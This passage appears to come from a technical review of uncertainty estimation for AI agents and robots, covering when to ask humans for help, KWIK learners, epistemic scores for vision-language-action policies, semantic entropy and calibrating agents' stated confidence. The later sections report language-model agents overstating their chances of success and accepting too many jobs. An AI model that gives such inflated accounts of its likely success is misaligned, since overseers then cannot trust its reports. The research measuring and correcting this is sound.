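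For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step in each example, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. They compared KnowNo with a method that adds up uncalibrated confidences, after adjusting that method to reach the same rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with help |
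|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, uncalibrated | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, uncalibrated | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans with fewer questions, but the robot still needed a person in 92% of the sorting trials. It completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, below the 85% target, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration examples, so it is better suited to ambiguous instructions than to unfamiliar states.

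When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with one with worse confidence estimates, plans still met the target, but the share of decisions that needed help rose to 86%. Under this design, poor confidence estimates waste people's time instead of causing errors. *ENCP* (2026) uses the size of the prediction set in a similar way for simulated navigation, where the unaided agent reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes. The simulator supplies the help without mistakes, so the experiment doesn't test how human errors would affect the result.

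A fixed budget for help removes the need for correct probabilities, but the agent can still miss the budget. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model passes a decision to a larger one when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The researchers used episodes that the small model played alone to set the threshold for a chosen average number of calls to the large model per episode. Once the large model starts making decisions, the agent reaches different states and the later uncertainty scores change, so the number of calls can drift from that average.

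### Predicting whether help will help

A high score does not mean that someone else would do better. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used YRC-Bench to compare 23 ways of deciding when a weaker agent should hand control to an expert. The 19 environments include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They change between training and testing, and the agent has no access to the expert until the test. Each step under expert control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. The benchmark averages performance over a range of these fractions, so a method cannot do well by always handing over control.

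Scores computed from the agent's own outputs, such as the entropy of its action probabilities, did significantly better than a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method was best in more than three environments, but with 23 methods compared, the wins would be spread out even if several methods were good.

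Danesh and colleagues also trained a help-requesting policy directly on the test tasks, with the expert present. It did much better than the best practical method in 10 environments. An agent would not have this access before deployment, so the result indicates how much room for improvement remains. It is not a fair comparison of learned requests with thresholds. In 15 environments, such policies worked better with the raw observation, either alone or combined with the agent's internal signals, than with those signals alone. The agent's own uncertainty evidently leaves out much of what determines whether it needs help.

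Jiang, Paris and colleagues ran a fairer test of learned requests in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026). They trained a policy on 134 simulated exploration episodes. Its network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's intervention would achieve, which are close to the two quantities that the cost rule compares. Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it had detected.

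| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts were fewer and more useful than those from the fixed rule. However, the fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10, so it did not measure uncertainty. In simulation, with help modelled on expert operators, the robot explored 199 m² under the fixed rule, 219 m² when thresholds on the two predictions triggered the alerts, and 232 m² under the full learned policy. Simple thresholds on better predictions therefore gave more than half of the gain.

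The source of the uncertainty also matters. In *When to ASK* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent consults a language model when the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is high. The reasoning is that general knowledge can also resolve ambiguous observations, such as two corridors that both look like the way out. Consulting the model can help when it has information the agent lacks, but not when the uncertainty comes from true randomness, such as gusts of wind.

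### Learners that know what they know

All of these methods would be safer if the agent were guaranteed never to give a confident wrong answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a type of learner, called KWIK, with such a guarantee. For each input, the learner must either predict the output or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its predictions must be accurate to within ε. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

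Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known features, and the learner does not know the weights. It has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can be certain that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, because those features are the difference between the first two. The features (0, 0, 1) are not a linear combination of the ones it has seen, so it must answer "I don't know". After each such answer it observes the cost of a road whose features are linearly independent of the earlier ones, so it can give this answer at most three times. An ordinary regression might set every weight to 1, which fits both observations exactly, and an agent using it might never discover that a road it avoids has a lower cost.

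With noisy outcomes the limit is higher. To estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, the learner needs

(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

observations. That is 185 for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for an error of at most 0.01.

A learner that never guesses may also have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a rule holds only when certain ones of n yes-or-no conditions are all true. A learner that may guess can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, while the number of "I don't know" answers a KWIK learner needs may grow like 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make a limited number of mistakes so that they say "I don't know" less often.

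The simplest general KWIK method resembles an ensemble. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. If the true rule is among the hypotheses, a unanimous answer must be correct. An ensemble of five neural networks lacks this guarantee because it contains only five of the many networks that fit the data.

Keeping track of all of them would not solve the problem either. Even a single rectified linear unit can output zero for nearly all inputs, responding only in a narrow range of directions. Observing zero in one direction reveals little about the others, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes this using the eluder dimension, which limits how often a learner can meet inputs that its earlier data leave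 uncertain and is already exponential for one such unit. The textbook adds that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better in this case.

KWIK guarantees also require that the true function be among the hypotheses and stay the same. Li, Littman and Walsh left the case where it is not among the hypotheses as an open problem. The change to the lander's engine alters the true function, so it violates the second requirement, as it did for the Gaussian process bounds.

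Later theoretical work covers agents that learn while acting and cannot undo some mistakes. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either asks a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm asks less and less often and eventually does almost as well as the mentor.

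*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this result with a rule that the agent follows its learned policy if the current state is close to states it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. The rule needs a meaningful measure of distance between states, so an agent that relies on camera images would face the same difficulty as a Gaussian process that compares raw pixels.

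## Robot and language agents built on large pretrained models

The lander's engineer can look up every state in the training flights, but nobody can do that for an agent built on a large pretrained model, such as a language model trained on much of the public internet. Its developers may know which demonstrations or practice tasks they added, but they cannot list everything that the original data made familiar. Ensembles also take more compute, because each extra member is another large model to train and run. A single decision may be hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) or a block of movements for the next few seconds, rather than one of four engine commands, and a warning score has to reduce all of that to one number.

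### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy receives camera images, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction, and outputs a chunk of future actions. In SmolVLA, a small VLA, a pretrained vision-language model processes the inputs. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a chunk of 50 consecutive actions. Different noise gives a different chunk, so the variance or entropy across several sampled chunks can serve as a simple warning score.

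That score mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) applies the law of total variance to these actions and counts the variance that one fixed policy produces from different noise as aleatoric. Samples from one policy do not show the epistemic part. Their variance can be high in a familiar kitchen merely because some demonstrators grasped a cup by the handle and others by the rim.

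In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (October 2026), Keller, Bloße and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single finished policy without changing it. They run the policy on observations from its training demonstrations and record its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally from each observation. They rescale the embeddings so that no direction dominates the distances, then use them as the training inputs of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. The score for a new observation is the posterior variance from the formula given earlier, with a prior variance of 1 and a small constant λ as the noise variance. That formula does not use measured outcomes, so the method needs no labels. With λ = 0.001 and a single recorded embedding nearby, the score is 0.001 at that embedding, 0.75 where the kernel has fallen to a half,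 and almost 1 far away. One version of the score uses the vision-language model's embeddings, and another uses the action expert's.

Keller and colleagues tested both on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with a policy that at first had demonstrations of only three of them. They measured how well each task's uncertainty matched its failure rate. They also handed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy and measured the gain in success, on a scale where 0 is the gain from choosing situations at random and 1 is the gain from the best choice in hindsight. The first two result columns average over the original policy and one with added demonstrations, and the last column covers only the policy with added demonstrations.

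| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with task failure | Handover gain, all tasks | Handover gain within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, vision-language embeddings | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Variance, action-expert embeddings | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of sampled action chunks | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Token entropy | 1 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
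| Number of demonstrations of the task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |

The new scores matched the two-policy ensemble with much less computation. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of graphics-processor time with the vision-language version and 38.8 with the ensemble. But counting each task's demonstrations did at least as well as any of the scores, so these tests mainly measure how well a score identifies which tasks the demonstrations cover. Identifying this is still useful for a new task, for which no count exists. Within a task, no score was much better than chance, partly because the same starting situation often led to success in one run and failure in the next.

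The same coverage effect explains the moderate result for the entropy of sampled action chunks. Before the policy received more demonstrations, its sampled actions varied more on the seven tasks it had not been trained on, and the rank correlation between entropy and a lack of demonstrations was 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.21 once every task had some demonstrations.

To create larger differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues altered the starting observations in 17 ways, using policies trained on all ten tasks. The action-expert version separated altered from normal observations with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the vision-language version and 0.80 for the ensemble. It detected every instruction that named objects missing from the scene, although the instruction and the scene were each familiar. Its AUROC was only 0.62 when the robot's reported hand position was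 3 cm off, whereas a separate score computed only from the position data detected this error perfectly.

The score also detected a single typo in the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.97. The pretrained model must have seen many typos, but the score measures familiarity only against the robot demonstrations. Such alarms do not necessarily mean that the policy will fail. Some changes that the action-expert version detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others detected equally well made the policy fail every time. Changes to the scene that this version detected only moderately well reduced the success rate by about 40 points. These results come from one small policy in one simulator, and Keller and colleagues did not test whether an alarm would sound before a failure or how often it would sound in normal episodes.

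Turning such a score into a probability of failure requires recorded outcomes. *VLAConf* (May 2026) also uses a frozen policy's internal features to score how well successful demonstrations support the current situation, then calibrates that score using the outcomes of past runs. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (July 2025) instead proposes combining the policy's confidence across rewordings of the instruction and recalibrating each part of the action separately.

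### Different words, same meaning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so engineers can compute an entropy at each position and average it over the output. This token entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in phrasing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the three are equally likely, the entropy over wordings is 1.58 bits, although there is no uncertainty about the city.

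Semantic entropy removes this effect. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. The three answers above form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. If six of ten samples name Paris and four name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits however the model words its answers.

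If all ten samples name Lyon, the semantic entropy is zero again. Every score based on sampling has this weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake each time gives consistent answers. An ensemble whose members share an error fails in the same way. Reinforcement learning may make the problem more common, because training for the highest average reward can concentrate a model's probability on single outputs, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026) explains.

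Token probabilities can also be uninformative about confident mistakes. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) examined 164 programs written by the model CodeLlama, of which 108 failed their tests. Average token confidence was 0.956 in the failing programs and 0.962 in the passing ones. The gap was larger for the least confident tenth of tokens, at 0.651 and 0.703 respectively, so averaging over a whole program hides some of the difference.

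Deciding which outputs are equivalent is also harder for agents. Lin and colleagues note that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences, not only their meaning. Two differently worded searches may find the same page, and changing one character in a command may make it delete a different file.

Bouchard and Chauhan (August 2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared whole runs of agents that used software tools in four sets of tasks, three of which involved serving simulated customers. They repeated each task three times and measured agreement between runs, either by comparing actions or by having another language model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. For each of five models and each task set, they took the best score of each type. The average AUROC for predicting success was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 when the agent judged its own transcript,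 0.71 for agreement in actions and 0.69 for judged outcomes. Choosing the best scores after seeing the results inflates all four averages.

Agreement between runs was not a reliable signal when the agent repeated the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telephone-company tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than chance. A task also can't be repeated if its first run has changed something in the world.

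### Combining the steps of a run

An agent produces a confidence score at every step, and researchers commonly summarize a run by the first, last, average or lowest score, or by the product of them all. This choice had a large effect in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone-company tasks, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 when they averaged it over the run and 0.228 when they used only the first turn. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) likewise found that the way of combining steps can matter more than the uncertainty method.

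As with the ten landings earlier, multiplying the steps' probabilities is right only if their errors are independent. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, counting a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates at the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all 20 were correct. The true figure was 62%, because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs. *UProp* (June 2025) addresses this dependence by splitting the uncertainty at each step into a part from the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions.

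### Asking the agent how confident it is

The simplest method is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues describe early evidence from 2022 that large language models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that tuning them with human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable. Agents given long tasks have been less well calibrated.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to predict their success after every action in 500 software-repair tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after finishing than after their first step, and models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. In another experiment, models could accept jobs that paid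 $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had one copy of each model write solutions to 100 harder software tasks. Other copies predicted each solution's success, either before the work began or after reading the result. The study found large gaps between predicted and actual success.

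| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished solution did not help, though with only 100 tasks the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Predictions made during the work fell as it went on, but the drop was not useful for identifying failures. Claude's predictions fell by an average of 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but ordinary recalibration reduced it to 0.01, so the instruction had mainly lowered all the estimates.

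Li, Yu and colleagues (August 2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions that required many web searches. The models' stated confidence at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score, including token entropy, had an AUROC above 0.60, and combining several scores did not help. The average stated confidence at that point was 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

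Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned its current search at least once in 87% of runs, so its earlier confidence was about a path it no longer followed. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less often, the AUROC halfway through a run was between 0.66 and 0.78. Even these figures slightly overstate how well a live monitor would perform, because the halfway point is known only after a run ends.

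The final AUROC on the command-line tasks was also high, from 0.79 to 0.87, so the use of software tasks doesn't alone explain the poor results of Kaddour and colleagues. A likelier reason is that the reviewers in their study could read the code but not run it, while the command-line agents ran commands and saw the results.

A signal that arrives only at the end of a run can still guide a fallback if the task allows a second attempt. In the research tasks, restarting after a run that ended with low confidence gave more correct answers than stopping to reflect whenever confidence fell during the run, and took a similar number of steps. Restarting is possible in these tasks because a web search leaves nothing to undo, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot start over.

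Stated confidence may also add no information beyond the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues compared it with a baseline that used only the step count. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the run would succeed.

| Score | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of the steps' stated confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
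| Number of steps so far | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Agents that succeed tend to finish early, so a run that is still going after 40 steps has probably gone wrong. The agents did not lower their estimated chances of success enough to reflect this. Qwen3.5-9B's stated probability was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Averaging the calibration error over all steps partly hides this pattern. In a separate test on questions that require several searches, applying the same correction at every step reduced the average error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

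### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Developers often improve language models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and the model gets no reward for expressing doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026) found that models were already overconfident on mathematics problems before this training, with calibration errors above 0.3, and that the training made them more overconfident.

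Damani, Puri and colleagues (July 2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.20 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, an honest statement about an answer with probability p earns p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

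They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and tested it on those questions and on six other collections.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
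| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers in both tests and the AUROC was at chance, as would happen if the model gave near-certain confidence for every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated this error on familiar questions and halved it on the others, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for the cost rules discussed earlier. The other question collections were unfamiliar only in that this round of training had not included them, since nobody checked what the pretraining data contained.

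*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) extended the idea to agents. The agent states its confidence at every step, and the reward compares that confidence with the outcome of the whole run. Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from three simulated environments: ALFWorld, the text game TextWorld and the online shop WebShop.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length |
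|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Stated confidence improved in all three environments, but in two of them a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. Training reduced token entropy about sixfold, and its AUROC fell to 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop, which means that entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed runs than on steps from successful ones. An alarm based on token entropy could therefore stop working after an update that improves the agent's stated confidence.

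Hathidara also trained an agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward used. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare, since only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful runs while the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. Ranking improved less. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

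The gain came mostly from recognising hard tasks earlier. When the agent attempted the same task several times, training did not measurably improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones in ALFWorld. Training improved this ability slightly in TextWorld, where the AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so these experiments do not test whether the improved confidence would carry over to a new environment.
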